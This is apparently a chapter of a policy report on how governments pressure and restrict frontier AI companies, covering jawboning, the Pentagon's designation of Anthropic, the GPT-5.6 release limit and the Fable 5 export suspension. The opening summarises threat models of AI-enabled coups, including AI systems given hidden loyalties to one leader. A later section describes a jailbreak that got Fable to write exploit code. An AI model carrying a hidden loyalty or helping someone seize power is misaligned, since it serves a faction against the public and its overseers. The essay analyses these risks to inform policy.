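Fusion would be most dangerous if AI let the people in charge act without anyone else's cooperation. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders or warn outsiders. AI systems that replaced these people might obey a single leader. A company executive could also give the systems a hidden loyalty that carried over into military systems, or a few people could keep the most powerful models for themselves.

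In one scenario, a head of state cites national security to put all frontier AI development under a new agency, and gains sole access to a huge AI workforce. His party uses it to win landslide elections. He then has AI systems watch the population and pick opponents to prosecute. He also stages a cyberattack on essential infrastructure, blames a foreign power, and uses the attack as an excuse for emergency powers. Eventually he replaces the legislature.

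The scenario begins with the state taking over AI development. A regulator that could only audit companies or veto releases would not give the president an AI workforce. A government could still use safety as an excuse for a takeover, since a single project might slow the race between companies and protect model weights from theft. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge these benefits but advise governments to avoid centralising development unless other risks make it necessary.

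They also warn that AI revenue could make governments less accountable, as oil revenue often does, by reducing their dependence on taxpayers. Owning half the shares in the largest AI companies might give a government a great deal of such revenue. Thierer's broad taxes would not fully avoid the problem either if AI companies came to earn most of the country's income.

They call for more oversight, with technical experts in both the executive and the legislature. They suggest that regulation could require approval before especially dangerous development or deployment. They also want military AI to come from several independent projects, so that no one supplier could subvert all of it. Where a capability is too dangerous to publish, they want auditors and politicians from several parties to have the same access as the head of state. The fusion argument begins with access for officials, and their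 remedy keeps that access on the condition that the president's rivals have it too.

By that standard the June 2 order is badly designed, because it arranges early access for agencies that answer to the president and gives Congress no part in the testing. The draft order against "interfering" would be worse, because Davidson and colleagues count a company's terms of service among the few safeguards that a leader can't remove alone.

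Their scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts. In April 2025 they thought AI was far too weak to carry out such plans, and they made no claim about how many leaders would try. They also describe a chief executive who automates his company's staff and builds an army of small drones when the government tries to break up the company. A country that left AI companies alone to avoid fusion would still face that danger.

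### Whether civilian rules can keep the two apart

Defenders of regulation reply that arm's-length civilian rules would separate the state from the companies. The Week reports that Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, a former adviser to President Biden, have called for compulsory audits by independent expert bodies under government supervision. An auditor would examine the model and officials would receive a report, so nobody who wanted to use the model for spying or war would need access to it. The draft Great American AI Act would have given rule-making power to a civilian body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Rules that apply to every large developer also give officials less to bargain with than private agreements with each one.

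One objection is that a civilian regulator belongs to the same government as the army and the Treasury. If the president can dismiss the regulator's head, he can protect a company whose shares the government owns or whose models the military needs. A similar conflict of interest arose in American offshore drilling, where a federal agency, the Minerals Management Service, both collected the government's royalties from oil companies and policed the safety of their rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010 and killed eleven people, the Interior Department divided those jobs among separate agencies.

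That example partly supports both sides. Governments know how to assign earning money from an industry and restraining it to separate offices, but in this case they did so only after a disaster. For AI, a statute could forbid the testing agency from buying or using the models it examines, and keep any government-owned shares in a non-voting fund outside the regulator's control. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs would matter even more, because they could sue a company that the federal government had decided to protect.

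Evidence about how officials treat their partners would help settle the disagreement. The counter-reply would look right if the government took shares in OpenAI but not Anthropic, and then delayed Anthropic's models for faults it tolerated in OpenAI's. It would look wrong if a civilian regulator held back a model that the Pentagon wanted and the president let the decision stand. An order against a company the government disliked would prove little, since the government would have no reason to protect it. Outsiders could make these comparisons only if the regulator published its reasons for approving models as well as for blocking them.

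## Jawboning: government pressure without legal orders

Jawboning is government pressure on an AI company or other private party through threats, requests or favours instead of a legal order. It works because most large companies need something from the government, such as a licence, a contract, approval for a merger or the end of an investigation.

Suppose an AI company wants to buy a chip designer, and an official reviewing the purchase asks the company to postpone a new model by a month. No law requires the company to agree. The delay would cost $50 million, and losing the purchase would cost $2 billion. If the managers see even a 5 percent chance that refusing would block the purchase, refusing has an expected cost of $100 million, so they will probably accept the delay. The official never has to mention the purchase or give written reasons, and there is no order for a court to review.

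An agency with a narrow legal power could use it in this way to obtain things Congress never authorised. That would undermine premise 5 of the check argument, that regulation does not create a larger uncontrolled power.

### Persuasion, coercion and retaliation

An official who only argues for a request is trying to persuade, and the company can refuse without fear of punishment. Coercion begins when the official threatens to use government power against the company if it refuses. The official retaliates by punishing the company for something it has already said or done.

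American courts have worked out these distinctions mainly in speech cases. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had pressed book distributors not to carry titles it found objectionable. The commission could not ban a book, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited them afterwards. The Supreme Court held this unconstitutional. According to Middle Tennessee State University's account of the later case law, officials may not do indirectly, by coercing a private party, what the Constitution forbids them to do directly.

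*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the principle to a regulator. Maria Vullo headed New York's Department of Financial Services, which oversees insurers. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that she had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. The opinion, quoted in JURIST's *SCOTUS unanimously backs NRA on First Amendment ruling* (2024), allows officials to criticise beliefs forcefully but not to "use the power of the State to punish or suppress disfavored expression".

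To tell persuasion from coercion, several appeals courts weigh four factors, according to the Congressional Research Service:

- the official's choice of words and tone
- whether the official has regulatory power over the recipient
- whether the recipient took the message as a threat
- whether the message mentioned harmful consequences

Even plaintiffs with a strong claim may get little relief. In 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from the NRA's suit because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

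People harmed by a company's compliance with a government request face a further obstacle, because they seldom have the evidence to challenge it in court. The company knows what the official said but may not want a fight. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued, alleging that the Biden administration had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and other subjects. The Supreme Court found that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so it never decided whether the pressure was lawful. They could not show that officials had caused the removals, since the platforms had their own rules and had often enforced them before officials contacted them, or that the same thing was likely to happen to them again.

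### Three requests about a critical report

Suppose an AI company is about to publish a report criticising the use of AI to track protesters. Three officials want the company to withdraw it.

| Request | Power over the company | Tone and consequences | Likely answer under the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A senator calls the report irresponsible in a speech and asks the company to withdraw it | Little, acting alone | Harsh, but no threat | Persuasion |
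| The official reviewing the company's merger phones to say that withdrawing the report would help "the relationship" | Great | Friendly, with a possible hint | Uncertain |
| A cabinet secretary writes that the department will cancel the company's contracts unless the report is gone by Friday | Great | An explicit threat | Coercion |

The phone call is the hardest to judge. A court would ask what else the official said and whether the merger review slowed after the company refused. If the company gave in, it would probably never go to court.

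Threats involving government contracts are harder to assess because the government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. Courts may balance a contractor's right to speak against the government's interest in running its services well. Threatening a contractor over a report unrelated to its work would probably still be unconstitutional.

All three answers are less certain if the officials want the company to withhold a model instead of a report. The First Amendment protects expression, and courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model is expression. The company could also argue that the officials lacked legal authority or denied it a fair hearing, but those arguments work best against a formal decision.

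### The contract terms Anthropic would not drop

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began as a contract negotiation. Both sides accept most of the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these limits. Before the dispute, the Pentagon had been a satisfied customer. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

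That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that surveillance law was not written for what AI can do with information about Americans, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, and cut it off from the Pentagon's other partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it. This was jawboning,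 because no law required Anthropic to accept the terms and Hegseth named a penalty for refusing them.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about dealing with it, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue that year.

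### The case against letting a supplier set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Unlike the president to whom military commanders answer, Amodei was not elected. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had once suggested the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object.

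Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, made a more moderate case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to the uncertainty created when a supplier the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

Part of this is right. Officers planning an operation need to know that their tools will work, and the Pentagon should be free to reject a supplier whose terms do not suit it. Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives also resembles premise 4 of the check argument. But advocates of regulation want officials to be able to stop a company from doing something dangerous, whereas Hegseth wanted to use a model in ways its developer considered dangerous. By threatening to compel supply, he claimed directive power. The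 need for reliable tools justifies much less than what he did. It gives the Pentagon a reason to stop using Claude, but not to forbid a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to write its advertisements.

### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
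| Who might pose the risk | An "adversary" | Any person |
| Early ruling | March 26: judge blocks the government's actions | April 8: court leaves the designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Motive, according to the court | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of contract terms |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it had no such access, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. The remaining justification was a lack of "trust", which Michael attributed largely to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile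 manner through the press". Lin cited *Vullo* for the point that officials can attack speech by attacking a company's business relationships.

The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin did not believe this. The restrictions were two years old, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. On March 4, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April, according to news reports, the National Security Agency was deploying Anthropic's Mythos model. Lin still stressed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

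The officials' posts made their motive unusually easy to prove. *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026) criticised them for publicly lambasting a business, but if they had kept quiet, a court would have had much less evidence.

A week after Lin's ruling, Michael said that Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The designation under the 2018 law remained in force because the federal appeals court in Washington had declined to suspend it. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court had weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

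On September 25 the appeals court upheld the designation. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that this requires hostile intent. The majority disagreed, reading "manipulate" to mean only skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something. It therefore judged Anthropic by "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case. The court also rejected the constitutional claims. In its view, the designation stemmed from Anthropic's refusal to agree to contract terms, not from its speech, a view summarised in the title of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing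 to Agree* (2026).

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was concerned with deceptive acts by "nefarious actors", and she warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable would count as a risk. Her reading seems better, because the list begins with sabotage and malice. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to a different kind of threat.

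The ruling makes future jawboning easier. A Pentagon negotiator no longer has to threaten a supplier openly, because suppliers now know that refusing a contract term can lead to a designation and that a court has upheld one.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

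Anthropic could bring these cases because the Pentagon had carried out its threat. If the company had given in on February 26, a judge would have had no designation to examine.

### The request to limit GPT-5.6

OpenAI did give in to a request four months later, though outsiders know far less about what happened. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, had cited security concerns and asked the company to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. The government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

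OpenAI agreed the next day. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that customers needed government clearance to get the model. The concern was probably genuine. According to Hiru News, a source told CNN that both the company and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos, whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials.

No law required OpenAI to do this. The June 2 executive order had made early government access voluntary, and agencies had not finished the framework for it. OpenAI said a staggered release was not its preferred way to launch a model. On July 8, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had lifted the restrictions, though a White House official denied giving OpenAI a "green light," saying the company had never needed one. The next day, Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during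 talks with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but did not say what they were, according to Fortune (2026).

Nobody has reported an explicit threat, and Altman called the talks collaborative. But about two weeks before the request, the Commerce Department's export controls had forced Anthropic's best models off the market, so officials hardly needed to threaten OpenAI. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* observes that working with the government on a launch no longer seemed very voluntary. Under the four-factor test, the request's polite wording favours the government, but its power over OpenAI and its recent treatment of Anthropic favour a finding of coercion. Even if a court found coercion, it might decide that a model release is not speech.

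OpenAI had little reason to sue officials who could help or delay its next model. A start-up that was refused access would have had better evidence than the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, because OpenAI said publicly that it was restricting access at the government's request. But the restrictions lasted only about two weeks, ending long before a court could have ruled.

The delay may have been good for the public, since it gave the approved partners time with a model that could find flaws in software, but nobody outside the talks can judge whether it was. It is also hard to tell whether officials treat companies equally. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that, days before the request, OpenAI had released a cybersecurity model that rivalled Mythos and met much less political pushback than Anthropic had. Officials may have favoured OpenAI, or they may have known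 of a difference between the models, but they published no reasons that would settle the question.

### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

A plainly lawful investigation can also put pressure on a company. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The commission reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

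A subpoena is a legal demand, so the investigation is not jawboning in itself. Congress gave the FTC power over deceptive business practices in 1938, and a company that promises secure testing and then loses control of its agents is an obvious subject for an investigation under that power. The investigation would become jawboning if officials offered to drop it in return for something consumer law does not require, such as a change in a company's terms for military customers.

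On the public evidence, the FTC's investigation of Anthropic looks more like law enforcement than punishment. There are grounds to suspect punishment, because the administration had been fighting Anthropic since February and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is openly suspicious of AI companies' lobbying. But the investigation began in the summer, before he voiced that suspicion in September, and it also covers OpenAI, which had done what the White House asked.

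That judgement could change if the commission's questions strayed from what companies had told their customers, or if it pursued Anthropic over incidents that it ignored at a friendlier company. Courts can intervene in such cases. In August 2025 a federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, after finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. But Anthropic has said that the current investigation could be costly and lead it to change how it designs its models. An investigation may have those effects even if the commission never brings a case.

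### Whether a safety law would add to the leverage

Opponents of frontier regulation can object that every new power gives officials another way to threaten companies, and *Vullo* supports this objection. According to the NRA, Vullo's leverage came from ordinary insurance rules that weren't meant to control speech. New York has since put its AI office in the department she used to run. A future head of that department might offer to overlook a company's late incident report if the company withdrew a critical study.

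Advocates can reply that officials applied plenty of pressure in 2026 without any safety law. Hegseth relied on procurement laws from 2010 and 2018 and threatened to use another from 1950. The request to OpenAI followed an export-control order, and the FTC is using its consumer protection powers. Officials would keep all of these powers even if every AI safety bill were defeated.

Congress had not passed a frontier safety law, so federal officials had none to misuse. Their actions show that they already have a great deal of leverage, but don't rule out that a new law would give them more.

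The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model, would not have protected Anthropic from the Pentagon, because that dispute concerned the terms of a military contract. It might even have made Anthropic's position worse. Commerce Secretary Lutnick serves the same president as Hegseth and could have threatened to suspend Claude. He would have needed to allege an imminent catastrophe, which is harder to invent than a lack of trust, but Claude could have been off the market for weeks before a court reviewed the evidence.

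The bill might have helped OpenAI, which could have asked officials to follow the bill's procedure or leave the company alone. But a first order could last up to 45 days. A company would often accept a voluntary two-week delay rather than risk a 45-day suspension, and the Secretary would then never have to justify an order. Quick review by a judge would weaken the threat by making it less risky to refuse.

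A disclosure law like SB 53 creates much less leverage, because the officials who receive a company's reports cannot stop it from selling a model. Such a law would also have done little to help either company in 2026. Anthropic would have gained more if Congress had amended the 2018 procurement law to require evidence of hostile intent before the Pentagon could exclude a supplier.

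## Legal limits on the regulator's own power

Voters choose the president, who chooses the Commerce Secretary, but they have no say in who runs Anthropic. This is the simplest reason to consider a public regulator more accountable than a company, but it is a weak one, because an election every four years gives people very little control over a single decision, and most voters will never hear why an official stopped one model and allowed another. The law therefore also has to limit officials. It can state what they must find before they act, require them to hear objections, and let a judge overrule them. In Pettit's view, a state that escapes such controls dominates its citizens even if it governs well. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced two AI models off the market under hardly any of these limits.

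### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners who defend computer systems. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even someone who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

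Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused, as Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The officials' concern was plausible. Wingrove and Metz (2026) note in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Anthropic itself had said in April that Mythos was too good at finding vulnerabilities to distribute widely.

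Anthropic replied the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the technique was narrow, that models already on sale could find the same flaws, and that probably no developer could yet prevent every jailbreak. It added that holding every company to this standard would practically stop new releases. Anthropic did not object in principle to the government having the power to block models. Amodei had called for compulsory outside testing two days earlier, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, and the company's statement asked for a fair and transparent statutory process.

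Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department had used such letters fairly often to control exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and does not publish them. Bloomberg published this one on June 16. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter's legal grounds are a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation meant to keep exports from helping the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

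Both grounds were weak. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals from everywhere. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using software over the internet is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

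The order could still be lawful if a conversation with Fable "releases" the model's technology to the user. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this, because the user sees only answers and never the model's weights or source code. The government could reply that a foreign rival can train its own model on a huge number of those answers. But with a lot of effort, someone can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, and the rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter was public, found the legal basis at least plausible. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include an answer that helps someone write a cyberweapon. But the letter restricted the models themselves, not particular answers.

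The government lifted the order in stages. On June 26 Lutnick let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments. The department had still not published its evidence, and Wingrove and Metz could not establish what Anthropic had needed to do to satisfy the department.

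### Presidential regulation

The law professors Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this way of governing presidential regulation. According to a review of their work in Jotwell, presidents rely on their own powers, which may come from a statute, the Constitution or both, instead of leaving an agency to write a rule. Most of these powers concern national security, foreign affairs or emergencies, but presidents use them to regulate the ordinary economy. Meyer and Sitaraman's examples include President Biden's rules for AI developers and the limits President Trump set in his first term on the technology that telecommunications companies can buy.

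Some consider action by the president alone less transparent, less accountable and less stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to publish draft rules and answer comments, but it does not apply to the president. Courts also defer more to presidents than to agencies, especially on national security. The next president can usually undo such action by signing a new order.

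Meyer and Sitaraman expect presidents to regulate this way more often, partly because Congress is deadlocked and partly because the Supreme Court has made ambitious agency rules harder to defend. Stricter review of ordinary rules has the perverse effect of giving presidents a reason to turn to powers that judges hardly review at all.

Ramzanali and Lenhart apply the term to the June order and to the request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6. The term doesn't fit the order exactly, because a department issued the order under a statute, but the order had the same defects. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy normally help review export licence applications.

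The order also reversed the administration's published policy without warning. In May 2025 the department had announced that it would drop Biden's export controls on AI models because they would stifle innovation. Trump's June 2 executive order, issued ten days before Anthropic needed a licence, had disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing", as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes.

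Presidential regulation is fast, which is a real advantage when hundreds of millions of people already use a model. Its defenders can also say that voters know whom to blame. But voters can blame a president fairly only if they know whether the danger was real. In June the government kept its evidence secret, so voters had to choose between trusting it and trusting a company with a product to sell.

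### A statutory standard and written reasons

A safety statute can limit officials by stating what they must find before they suspend a model. Export law had no such standard for jailbreaks. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that every AI model, like all software, will have vulnerabilities that need patching, so a government that may act on any vulnerability can act against any company. Lutnick's public explanation did little to limit that discretion. According to Bove (2026), he wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a test that almost any model could fail.

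If Congress had instead allowed a suspension only when a model gives attackers a serious ability they cannot get from models already on the market, the dispute would have depended on a test that anyone with access could run. Anthropic later ran one on eight other models, including some of its own older and weaker ones, and all eight could produce the same exploit code as Fable. Lutnick would have had no grounds for the order if government testers had found the same, but Anthropic would have lost its main argument if they had found that only Fable could produce the code.

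That standard has a flaw, because each company could point to the last dangerous model that somebody else released. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. Officials could build a better standard from these criteria, though a regulator should not simply adopt a test written by a company that has to pass it.

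A safety statute would also have removed the order's strangest feature, its restriction by nationality. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* suggests that officials used export control because it was the only legal tool they had, not because they particularly wanted to cut off Europeans. An American criminal can misuse a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can. A law about dangerous models could have addressed the danger directly, without checking the nationality of Anthropic's engineers.

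Written reasons would have let Anthropic respond to the government's security concern during the first weekend. The letter gave no details of the concern, and Anthropic said it had received evidence only verbally. Kessler later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, though he would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. If an evaluation existed on June 12, the department could have given it to Anthropic in confidence that evening, and the company could have answered it point by point.

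A regulator's reasons also matter to the public. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that some observers saw the order as further punishment for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. Dean Ball, who had worked in the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. A published explanation, even without the technical details, would have shown whether officials had compared Fable with OpenAI's models and why they treated the two companies' models differently.

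### Notice, a hearing and an appeal

Notice gives a company the chance to correct a mistake before an order takes effect. Sacks's account implies that Anthropic had some informal warning, but nobody has published a record of what officials asked for or how the company replied. A formal notice would have created that record. It might also have led to a narrower remedy, because Fable already routed some cybersecurity questions to an older model, and Anthropic could have offered to route many more while officials examined the report.

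A hearing would probably have exposed the order's side effects. Rozenshtein warned within days that barring foreign employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, but Lutnick didn't exempt them until June 26. The partners using Mythos 5 to defend computer systems also lost access to it, and a large group of cybersecurity experts soon said the government had made their work harder without a convincing reason.

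The first known lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court with nothing to block. Anthropic had reasons to negotiate rather than sue, because it had just filed confidentially to go public and wanted its product back quickly. Customers may want a ruling more than the company does, so a safety law should let them ask for one.

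Even a judge who ruled quickly would have had limited powers. Congress exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the part that lets people challenge an agency's decision as arbitrary. A challenger must instead argue that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. Legion had a good argument that the department had exceeded its powers, because it is doubtful that using Fable counts as an export. But if Congress passes the bill on remote access, that argument will no longer work, and a court might then have no way to consider whether the jailbreak was dangerous.

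### A time limit and separation from procurement

The order lasted 18 days. Officials told Anthropic they would lift the order once the company had dealt with their concerns, so it could not count on an end date. A 14-day limit would have expired on June 26, and Lutnick would have had to justify keeping Fable off the market for the last four days. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day limit on a first order would have made no difference. A short limit works better if each renewal requires fresh evidence, because otherwise an official can sign the same order again every two weeks.

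An order can still influence companies after it expires. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary framework, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A time limit on one order doesn't remove that threat. Removing it would require a rule that officials may restrict a model only through the procedure in the statute.

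The Commerce Department issued the June order and the Pentagon had the contract dispute, so the regulator was already formally separate from procurement. Yet Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic. A statute could forbid the regulator to discuss an open case with departments that buy AI, and require it to publish any contact that took place. Such a statute might not have prevented the order, but it would have made it much easier to tell whether the Pentagon was involved.

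The separation should also cover what the regulator receives from developers. On June 30 Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its models, staff to work alongside officials, and a large amount of computing power for testing and research. Some of this continued earlier work, and testers do need access, but the government had just shut down Anthropic's best product and could do so again. A law could limit the regulator to accepting what it needs to test a model, on the same terms for every developer.

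### Agency independence after Trump v. Slaughter

An official who follows all these rules may still lose the job over a decision the president dislikes. Congress used to protect some regulators from this by putting a commission in charge and letting the president dismiss its members only for serious faults. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that protection for the Federal Trade Commission and, in effect, for most similar agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided on June 29, the day before Lutnick lifted the controls.

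In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the Federal Trade Commission's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He said that keeping them would not fit his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, the only grounds for removal the statute allowed. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this restriction violated the separation of powers, and it overruled a 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who cannot answer for officials he cannot remove. The Court left open whether the rule covers bodies with no executive power, and it treated the Federal Reserve as a possible exception.

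An AI agency that wrote binding rules, investigated companies or blocked models would almost certainly exercise executive power. Congress could still call it independent, but the president could dismiss its head for refusing to suspend a critic's model. The Court's reasoning is close to premise 4 of the check argument, since both are based on voters having control over officials. But voters would have that control through one person, the president, who may have a grudge against the company.

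Legal scholars disagree about how much *Trump v. Slaughter* has changed. MacCarthy (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*, thinks the effect will be small, because presidents already chose the chairs of independent commissions, who set the agenda. He also points out that the president could always dismiss the head of the Food and Drug Administration, yet by custom specialists have made the decisions about drugs. He would still give a digital regulator five members from both parties. A majority would have to agree on each decision, and a president who dismissed too many members might leave the commission unable to act.

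MacCarthy's argument is persuasive for an agency's general policy, which should change when voters elect a different president, but it is less reassuring for an order against a single company. A new AI agency would have no long-standing custom protecting its specialists, and a president who can dismiss the member with the deciding vote can target a single decision much more precisely than one who can only choose the chair.

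Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, proposes giving much of the routine testing to private auditors instead. A president cannot dismiss an auditor's director, and Congress could require a formal process before the government cancelled an auditor's licence. He admits that auditors can have conflicts of interest too. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and her colleagues found that auditors whom factories chose and paid systematically underreported pollution. When auditors were assigned at random, paid from a common pool and checked more closely, their reports became more accurate and pollution fell. A federal agency would still have to oversee AI auditors, both to keep them honest and because the courts may limit how much public power Congress can give to private bodies.

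*Slaughter* interprets the federal Constitution's rules about the president, so it does not stop a state from protecting its own regulators. California could create an AI commission whose members the governor could dismiss only for misconduct.

### States as a limit on federal power

State laws divide authority over AI companies between the president's appointees and state officials, such as attorneys general, whom voters in California and New York elect separately. These officials can sue a developer that the federal government protects. But this limit works mainly against a federal regulator who does too little. No state could have switched Fable back on in June, because a valid federal order overrides state law.

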